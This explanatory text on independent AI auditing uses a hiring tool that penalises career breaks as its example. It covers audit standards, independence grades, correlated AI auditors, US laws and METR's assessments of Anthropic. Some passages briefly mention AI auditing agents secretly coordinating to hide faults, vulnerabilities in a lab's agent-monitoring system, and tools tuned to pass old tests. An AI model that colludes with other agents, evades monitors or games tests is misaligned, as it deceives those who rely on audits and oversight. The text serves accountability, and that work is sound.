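The software firm might reply that it already has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its work. To get the certificate, the firm has to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls for them, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. The firm decides which parts of its business the certificate covers.

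The certificate is evidence about how the firm manages AI, but it does not certify any product, so a firm that holds one could still sell a tool that penalises career breaks.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the organisations that issue these certificates. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, with requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know about AI. Under the general standard, certifiers may not sell management-system consultancy, and a person who has advised a client must wait at least two years before auditing it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year.

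A buyer should also check that the certifier is accredited. In many countries, a national accreditation body checks certifiers against these standards and watches some of their audits. Certifiers can operate without accreditation, so two certificates that look alike may be based on very different checks.

Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the certifier's impartiality but does not address whether the certifier's AI tools resemble the system being audited, or whether the client could have altered the evidence.

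### Two scales for independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that independence is a matter of degree. They grade evidence, and they also grade an auditor's independence by who controls the auditor and which components the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model family and version, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting |
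| 1 | A second team in the same organisation, with the same managers | Tools, filters or hosting, but the model version differs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud provider |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No trained component, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route |

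If the auditor or the audited company will not disclose which components it uses, the second grade cannot exceed 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander also require a named person, never an AI system, to issue the opinion.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 3 for control, but if it uses the audited company's own model to assess that system's account of itself, the audit gets 0 overall. The argument for this rule is that someone who wants an undeserved clean opinion needs to exploit only one weakness. They could capture the auditor, who can then ignore good evidence, or mislead an honest auditor with false evidence.

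Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that taking the minimum compares grades from different scales, since a 2 for control is not equivalent to a 2 for shared components. In their model, some audits with an overall grade of 1 catch more faults than some with a grade of 2. But averaging the three grades overrated 92% of the 64 possible combinations, compared with 27% for the minimum. They therefore recommend publishing all three grades and treating the minimum as a summary.

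Ghanem and Al-Bander are also a little generous in giving the top grade for control to the EU's notified bodies, the outside certifiers that assess some high-risk products. Companies usually choose and pay their notified body, so many of these bodies belong at grade 2 by the definition in the table.

The scales are for AI agents that act with little supervision. Ghanem and Al-Bander think a system that merely scores applications for a human decision-maker needs only a conventional audit. In the applicant's case, shared components therefore matter mainly if the auditor uses AI to do the audit.

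### Why several AI auditors may count as one or two

Auditors increasingly use AI because an AI agent can read every application, while a person could read only a sample. But an agent built on the same model as the screening tool may make the same mistakes. If the model scores applicants lower for an unexplained gap in a CV, a second copy of it will probably rate the low score as reasonable.

Adding more copies helps less than one might expect. Suppose each of n AI auditors misses a fault with probability p, and let r be the correlation between any two auditors' misses. If r is 0, their misses are unrelated, and if r is 1, they always miss the same faults. The variance of the auditors' average result is then:

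p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

A panel of m fully independent auditors would have a variance of p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent auditors that the panel is worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, two auditors are worth 2/1.5, or about 1.3 independent ones. Ten are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, and a hundred are worth 100/50.5, or about 1.98. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, which is 2 here, so no number of these auditors is worth more than two independent ones.

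A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study by Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were rating generated text, so the correlation might be higher or lower among auditors looking for faults. But the study suggests that buying models from different vendors reduces the correlation without removing it.

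The formula measures how much the panel's average can be trusted, but not the chance that every auditor misses a fault, which matters more if a single alarm is enough to start an investigation. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, showed that this chance can vary widely for the same correlation. If each auditor misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.44, all nine might miss a fault 4.6% of the time, because every copy misses certain faults. But if faults simply vary in difficulty, all nine might miss one only 0.9% of the time, slightly less often than two independent auditors would (1%). Testing auditors in pairs cannot show which case applies.

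### The 5.9% figure

Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate how many faults a fairly ordinary internal audit might find. In their example, a company uses an AI agent to check purchases, and its internal audit team rechecks the work with a second agent from the same model family, using ordinary logs. For faults that leave a trace in the logs, such as a duplicate invoice, they estimate that the second agent's findings lead the team to report only 5.9% of those the first agent missed.

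The figure is based on three assumptions: each agent misses 10% of faults, 90% of those misses have a cause both agents share, and the team reports 60% of the faults its agent catches. When the first agent misses a fault, the second also misses it about 90.1% of the time and catches it 9.9% of the time. Multiplying 9.9% by the 60% reporting rate gives 5.9%.

This number comes from a model, not from observed audits, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting it as an expected detection rate. It ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% as the shared portion of misses varies from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%. The model also leaves out any faults the human team would find by itself, so a team that did its own tests could do much better.

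The modelled rate is zero for two other kinds of fault: an operator rewriting the log, and the two agents secretly coordinating to hide something. The zeros depend on the assumption that ordinary logs would contain no usable evidence of either fault, not on the three inputs.

The comparisons between audits are more useful than the figure itself. In the model, an outside firm that uses the same model family as the audited company catches and reports 8.9% of most kinds of missed fault. An internal team with different models and tamper-proof records catches and reports at least 51.6%, or 30.6% on less favourable assumptions. This gap also comes from the assumed inputs, but it is a good reason to ask auditors which models their tools run on, as well as who pays them.

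The applicant's auditor can avoid most of this problem. A short conventional program can calculate the pass rates and compare the scores with and without career breaks. If the auditor uses a language model to read the recruiters' notes, the model should come from a different developer, and a person should reread a sample of the notes. These steps won't help if the program has a mistake or the auditor receives incorrect data.

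### Who has promised to hire an auditor

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control they agreed to:

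- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The voluntary safety accord between Trump and AI CEOs creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

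The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a report that still describes the accord as nonbinding.

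No deadline requires the auditors to finish anything. The dates are also awkwardly ordered, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is meant to judge it against. A careful auditor could use that month to help choose checkable criteria, although an auditor who writes the criteria has moved closer to consulting.

### State laws and pending proposals

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models to have an independent third-party audit every year. ML Strategies, a government relations consultancy, calls it the first such state requirement. The law also covers auditors' access, record-keeping and the publication of results. California's SB 53 instead accepts developers' own reports about their safety measures.

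California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for independent verifiers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. If the ban is as broad as that description, it would cover audits of hiring tools as well as frontier models. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition supports these measures and advised lawmakers on some of them.

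Other requirements are still proposals. Whitford's *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (August 2026) reported that state and federal lawmakers were proposing third-party auditors, and that the idea was disputed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes federal bills and industry proposals. According to the paper, outside assessment should reduce conflicts of interest, but experts still find it very hard to build tests that measure what they are supposed to.

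None of this would necessarily give the rejected applicant an auditor. The accord and the Illinois law concern the safety of frontier models, so even if they bind the developer, the developer's auditor need not look at hiring. Under the EU AI Act, the makers of most high-risk hiring tools will be able to assess their own compliance without a notified body. New York City requires an outside bias audit and bars auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But its definition of independence covers only the auditor's ties, not the auditor's tools or evidence.

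### What the accord leaves undefined

Desai calls the accord encouraging but objects that it does not specify who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might give a team of 20 full access for six months, while the other pays a former supplier to read its policies for a week.

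Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring it business and keep out some competitors. The criticism is still correct, judging by the published terms. O'Brien and Miller reported that earlier voluntary commitments, which AI companies made at the White House in 2023, also did not specify who would audit the technology.

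Other laws show that independence can be defined without much difficulty. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The six companies could write these rules into their contracts before 31 December.

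Qualifications are harder to define. Few people have both examined a frontier model in depth and worked as auditors, so requiring both could leave almost nobody to hire. Desai also worries that smaller developers may be unable to afford an audit designed for the largest ones.

### Who should pay

Most AI auditors work for the company they audit. This arrangement needs no new law or public money, and the company that profits from the system pays for the audit. But it also gives the auditor a reason to keep its client happy.

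Some of the best evidence about this conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because these changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. AI audits also involve more judgement than reading a pollution meter, which probably makes an auditor's leniency harder to notice.

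Insurers could pay for the audit instead. An insurer loses money if it believes a false clean report and then has to cover the damage, so it has a reason to want an accurate one. Insurers have inspected steam boilers on this basis since the nineteenth century. But this reason applies only to losses they cover. If the employer's policy excluded discrimination claims, its insurer would have no reason to investigate career breaks. If the policy covered them, the insurer might want an accurate audit but prefer to keep it confidential, because the applicant could use it in court.

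A public body could also appoint auditors and pay them from a common fund, or do the audits itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private market from scratch. This seems right for frontier models, but government assessment would be much harder to run for the thousands of employers that use hiring software.

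Public assessors also need staff and authority. The institute was commenting on a framework under which a federal agency would evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would have little effect. Independence from companies doesn't guarantee good work either. New York City's department overlooked most of the potential problems that state auditors found in the same bias audits.

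The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen under any of the three arrangements if the people harmed have no say in what the auditor examines.

### Inspecting the auditors

Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, but investors still rely on the audits, partly because other people check the auditors. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their audit clients and made board committees, instead of managers, responsible for hiring auditors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms' work and can fine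 them.

The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But the threat to its reputation didn't stop the firm from approving Enron's accounts, so it seems necessary to inspect auditors as well.

AI auditors have no equivalent inspector yet. California's register will list who is allowed to work as an auditor, but it won't show whether they did the work well. An inspector would need to open the files of finished audits and repeat some of the tests. For the screening tool, the inspector might rerun 50 of the applications the auditor tested and compare the scores.

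Inspectors should also examine the auditors' own AI tools. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, which found that none of the country's six largest audit firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality. They suggest that audit regulators require firms to publish the three independence grades whenever an AI agent contributes evidence.

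### The case for starting with voluntary audits

Supporters of voluntary, company-paid audits can point to the history of accounting. Many companies on the New York Stock Exchange published audited accounts before federal law required them to in the 1930s. By then, a profession existed to do the work, and it had some agreement on methods. AI auditing has much less of either, and a detailed law passed now might lock in poor methods for years. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

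Voluntary access has also produced useful findings. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk report, and its investigation at OpenAI corrected part of the company's account of the Hugging Face break-in. Companies may also be more helpful to auditors they invite than to auditors a regulator compels them to admit.

This argument supports starting with voluntary audits more strongly than it supports waiting long before the next step. A company can end a voluntary audit when it becomes inconvenient, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Voluntary audits would be more convincing if each company published its auditor's name, the fee, any other business between them, the agreed scope, and who decides what becomes public. Readers could then judge the auditor's independence, and lawmakers could learn from real contracts.

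In the applicant's case, the employer could similarly ask an outside mediator to name three firms with no ties to any of the four organisations, and let the applicant choose one. The employer would pay a fixed fee in advance, and the firm would send its opinion to both sides on the same day. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, this falls between grades 2 and 3 for control, because the employer still pays but does not choose the firm. The firm that wrote last year's bias report could still hand over its test files and answer questions about them.

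## Writing the opinion and judging how much it supports

The auditor has now rerun the applications, compared the logs and interviewed the recruiters. The applicant will see almost none of this work, so she has to judge from the opinion whether the tool treated her fairly and how sure the auditor is.

### The parts of an opinion

An auditor should write a separate conclusion for each claim, because the evidence for one may be much better than for another. The table shows what the auditor might write about the employer's promise never to penalise career breaks. All the findings and figures about the case in this section are invented.

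| Part | What the auditor might write |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tool never marks anyone down for a career break |
| Criterion | The employer's hiring policy: over repeated runs, removing a break should not change the average score by more than 2 points |
| Period | 1 January to 31 March |
| System version | Version 5, with hashes of its instructions and settings |
| Evidence seen | A frozen copy of the tool, the 12,000 logged applications, the instructions, six interviews |
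| Evidence refused or missing | The developer would not say when it last changed its model; the log lacks about 8% of rejections |
| Conclusion and confidence | The claim is false (reasonable assurance). In the 1,140 applications that mention a break, removing it raised the score by 10 points on average |
| Exclusions | Applications from recruitment agencies |
| Changes that end its validity | A new model, new instructions or new software for reading CVs |

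The missing evidence weakens this conclusion because, if the developer changed its model in February, the frozen copy may not match the tool that scored January's applicants. A reader told only that "the claim is false" would not know to ask the developer when it changed the model.

METR (2026) gives a good example of an evidence list in its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. The summary discloses that METR wrote the first draft and that Anthropic could then review and edit it.

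An auditor should also report separately whether a claim is true and whether the company has shown it to be true, because a simple "pass" would hide the difference. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of the evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

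### When an opinion expires

The auditor's conclusion about January to March remains valid for those months as time passes, though new evidence could overturn it. But readers eventually lose their reason to apply it to the tool as it is now.

A company may want an opinion to cover later versions of its model too. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of two models also applied to future models within a specified scope. This avoids a new assessment for every small update, but someone has to decide whether a new model falls within the scope, and the company has an interest in deciding that it does.

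The auditor can reduce this problem by making the opinion lapse after changes that others can detect. If the opinion includes a hash of the tool's instructions, the employer can compare it with the current hash each month, and a mismatch means the opinion no longer covers the tool. The comparison would not reveal a change to a model that the developer runs online, so the opinion should also have a fixed end date, perhaps six months away. After a minor change, the auditor could rerun the same 500 applications and extend the opinion if the scores barely change.

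### Three overstated conclusions

Suppose the auditor's first draft includes the sentence "The screening tool is fair to women." The tool passed 50% of the 5,700 men and 42% of the 5,700 women who stated their sex, a ratio of 84%. For warehouse jobs, the ratio was 71%. The remaining 600 applicants did not state their sex, and 270 of them passed. A better version would be:

> "From January to March, version 5 passed women at 84% of the men's rate, above the agreed minimum of 80%. For warehouse jobs the figure was 71%, below the minimum. We left out 600 applicants of unknown sex. In the least favourable case, including them would lower the overall figure to 76%."

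In the worst case, all 270 who passed were men and all 330 who failed were women. This is very unlikely, but the reader should know that the missing data could change the result.

The second draft conclusion is "A recruiter reviews every rejection." The auditor checked 400 rejections at random and found 24 where nobody had opened the application first, so the claim is false. Even for the other 376, the log shows only that someone opened the file:

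> "In 376 of 400 rejections, a recruiter opened the application before the rejection went out. In the other 24, nobody did. Recruiters closed 90 of the 376 applications within five seconds. We cannot tell how carefully they read the rest."

Auditors can also overstate a case against the employer. The third draft conclusion is "The employer rejected the applicant because she took a career break." This could imply that someone at the employer meant to do so, which the auditor did not investigate. The evidence supports something narrower:

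> "The log shows a score of 41 against a pass mark of 45. We ran her application 100 times with the career break and 100 times without it. Scores ranged from 39 to 43 with the break and from 49 to 53 without it. We conclude that she would probably have passed this stage without the break. We did not examine whether she would have got the job, or whether anyone intended the deduction."

The word "probably" is there because the developer would not confirm which model it was running that day. The narrower conclusion is still very useful to the applicant and would be much harder for the employer to dispute.

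### Opinions under the Digital Services Act

The yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They have produced one of the largest public collections of audit opinions on technology companies. Most of the act's duties concern matters such as advertising and content moderation rather than AI models, but the auditors also have to describe mixed results in a few words.

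| Opinion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor has remarks or suggests improvements |
| Negative | The platform failed to comply with at least one duty |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not reach a conclusion, and explains why |

In the second round, published in late 2025, nearly every platform got a negative overall opinion. Compact, a magazine from the audit firm KPMG, counts 19 negative opinions, one positive (Stripchat) and one positive with comments (Snapchat). Two more platforms, Temu and XNXX, did not publish their reports on time.

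KPMG (2026) reports much more favourable results for the same round, with 79% of opinions positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative, down from 11% negative the year before. Both counts can be right, because KPMG's percentages appear to cover conclusions on individual duties, and one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. If an audit covers 40 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94^40, or about 92%. In this round, 19 of the 21 overall opinions (90%) were negative.

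A reader therefore learns very little from the overall opinion alone, since almost everybody fails. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful, although "negative" covers a wide range there too. The audit report on Google's app store (Google, 2025) has a category called "negative – except for", meaning partial compliance. Google had already fixed some of the problems in this category. Accountants call an "except for" opinion qualified. They use it when a problem is material but limited, and give an adverse opinion when the problem affects the subject as a whole.

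The accountancy rules directly influence these audits. BDO (2025) audited the social network X under ISAE 3000, seeking reasonable assurance on whether X had complied with each listed requirement during the period. However, the platforms themselves define some of the compliance benchmarks (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025), so readers should check who wrote a criterion before relying on the conclusion.

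A positive opinion can also cover less than it seems to. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all 19 audit reports from the first round, in 2024. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a stated remedy. Most opinions on these articles were positive, with or without comments, and X was the only platform to get any negative ones. Such a positive opinion is good evidence that the paperwork exists, but it only weakly supports the claim that children are safer.

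In the same round, auditors issued four disclaimers for platforms that the European Commission was investigating over these duties. Auditors may reasonably hesitate to judge compliance while the regulator is still deciding what compliance means. But a disclaimer leaves readers knowing about as much as they did before the audit, so it is not a mild form of approval, and the investigation may be a reason for concern.

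### What a clean opinion is worth

Readers can estimate how much a clean opinion should reassure them using three numbers: the prior (the chance of a serious breach, as estimated before the audit), the audit's detection rate, and its false-alarm rate.

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 similar employers have committed a serious breach, so the prior is 20%. The audit detects the breach at 60% of these employers and wrongly reports a breach at 5% of the others. It therefore gives a clean opinion to 80 of the 200 employers with a breach and 760 of the 800 without one. A clean opinion lowers the chance of a breach from 20% to 80/840, or about 9.5%.

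In general, if p is the prior, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance of a breach after a clean opinion is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Now suppose half the employer's systems were out of scope. If breaches are equally likely in both halves, the detection rate falls to 30%, and the audit misses 140 of the 200 breaches. The chance of a breach after a clean opinion is then 140/900, or about 15.6%, so the reader would learn very little from this audit. If the employer had chosen the scope to avoid trouble, and 80% of the breaches were in the excluded half, the detection rate would be 12% and a clean opinion would lower the chance of a breach only to about 18.8%.

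The prior probability of a breach matters just as much. The table shows the chance of a breach after a clean opinion, with the false-alarm rate still at 5%.

| Chance before the audit | Audit finds 30% of breaches | Audit finds 60% | Audit finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 15.6% | 9.5% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 42.4% | 29.6% | 9.5% |

A finding of a breach is also uncertain. In the first example, 160 employers get an adverse opinion and 40 of them have done nothing wrong, so the chance that an employer with an adverse opinion committed a breach is 75%. The employer should therefore be able to contest the finding with evidence.

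A second clean opinion would lower the chance of a breach from 9.5% to about 4.2% if the two auditors made their mistakes independently. If the second auditor always made the same mistakes as the first, the chance would stay at 9.5%.

The calculation also changes if the employer can hide bad results. Suppose it can hire up to three independent auditors and publish only the first clean opinion. An employer with a breach would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6^3) of getting at least one clean opinion. The chance of a breach, given that published opinion, is about 16.4% rather than 9.5%. This is a good reason to ask whether the employer has commissioned other audits.

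All these calculations need a detection rate, and nobody knows the rate for most AI audits. An auditor could estimate its own rate by asking someone else to plant faults in a copy of the tool. If the auditor found 30 of 50, the rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the estimate is probably a little high. Without such a test, readers can try several rates and see whether their decision changes.

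### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An opinion is harder to judge when the company has withheld most of the evidence, as happened with METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

METR saw a lot of evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees to the eleven-week assessment. METR held around 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's longer list of evidence, which includes Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither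 requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

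| METR's estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and called this judgement very uncertain. The team was not unanimous about the overall conclusion and published the disagreement.

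Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts to avoid helping competitors. METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions, at least in general terms. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw that evidence might still disagree about the conclusion.

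Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion about the split, so the assessment provides no evidence about it either way.

Outsiders can still check part of the assessment by comparing the scores of released models over time to see whether progress has sped up. But Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely, and outsiders cannot test those. If Anthropic releases some of them later, outsiders could at least check whether the scores it gave METR were accurate. They have no comparable way to check the 80% estimate.

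Readers can also compare METR's findings with Anthropic's earlier statements. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been correct, but it was misleading in much the same way as "The screening tool is fair to women".

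For the rest, readers have to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of the company's models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures are reassuring, and it helps that METR contradicted Anthropic's public account. Anthropic's agreement with the conclusions is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a company may be happy to appear fast.

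A UK House of Commons committee has tried to see the missing evidence. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argues that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but does not rule out showing it to the committee in private. This seems right. The committee might leak the material or lack the expertise to interpret it, but Anthropic could limit both risks by letting a few members and a technical adviser read it in a secure room.

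### Whether companies respond

An accurate opinion may still change nothing. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined whether AI companies visibly act on what outside evaluators find. It drew on 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 1,120 findings about leading models and classified 211 as adverse, meaning that they might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

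Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. In 154 of those cases (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

Companies did not necessarily ignore 86% of the findings. A company might fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. It may have a good reason, since describing a repair in detail can help people attack models that still have the flaw, or it may simply not want to admit that the flaw existed. The figure also depends on which findings the researchers judged significant and which responses they judged proportionate, and other people might judge differently.

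The figure therefore measures how often the public can see a response, much as the New York study measured how often job seekers could find an audit. The lack of a visible response is still a serious problem, because even if a company has fixed the fault, its customers don't know whether the old finding still applies to the product they use.

Governments did not respond much more visibly. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these cases involved binding action. It compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking that problems have been fixed.

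### Following up a finding

Under the DSA, if an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures. The platform then has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out, and it must explain any recommendation it rejects. The applicant's auditor could ask for the same follow-up in its contract with the employer. For each finding, the opinion would name who has to act, by when, and what evidence would show that the repair worked.

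| Finding | Who acts | Deadline | Evidence of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool deducts points for career breaks | Software firm | 30 days | Removing breaks no longer changes scores |
| Women's pass rate is too low for warehouse jobs | Software firm and employer | 60 days | The ratio is at least 80% for the next quarter |
| Recruiters did not open some applications | Employer | 30 days | In a new random sample of 400, recruiters opened every one |

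Someone other than the company making the repair should then check it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this. A public list of findings should give such cases a status between open and closed, such as "repaired, not yet checked".

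To check the first repair, the auditor should rerun the 1,140 applications on the new version of the tool. It should also run applications the software firm has not seen, because the firm could have adjusted the tool to pass the old test. It should look for substitutes as well, since a tool that no longer deducts points for a career break might still deduct them for the number of years since someone's last job. The auditor should then recalculate the pass rates, because a repair to one part can affect the others.

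The original opinion should stay available after the company corrects its report. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's February report, one of the original version and one of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, along with an account of the differences. Readers can therefore see what was wrong and what the company did about it. If METR had replaced the first review with the second, Anthropic's report would have appeared sound from the beginning.

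Repairing the tool does nothing for applicants it has already rejected. Suppose 160 of the 1,140 applicants with career breaks failed but would have passed without the deduction. The employer should have a recruiter read those 160 applications, starting with the one from the applicant who complained, and tell each person the result.
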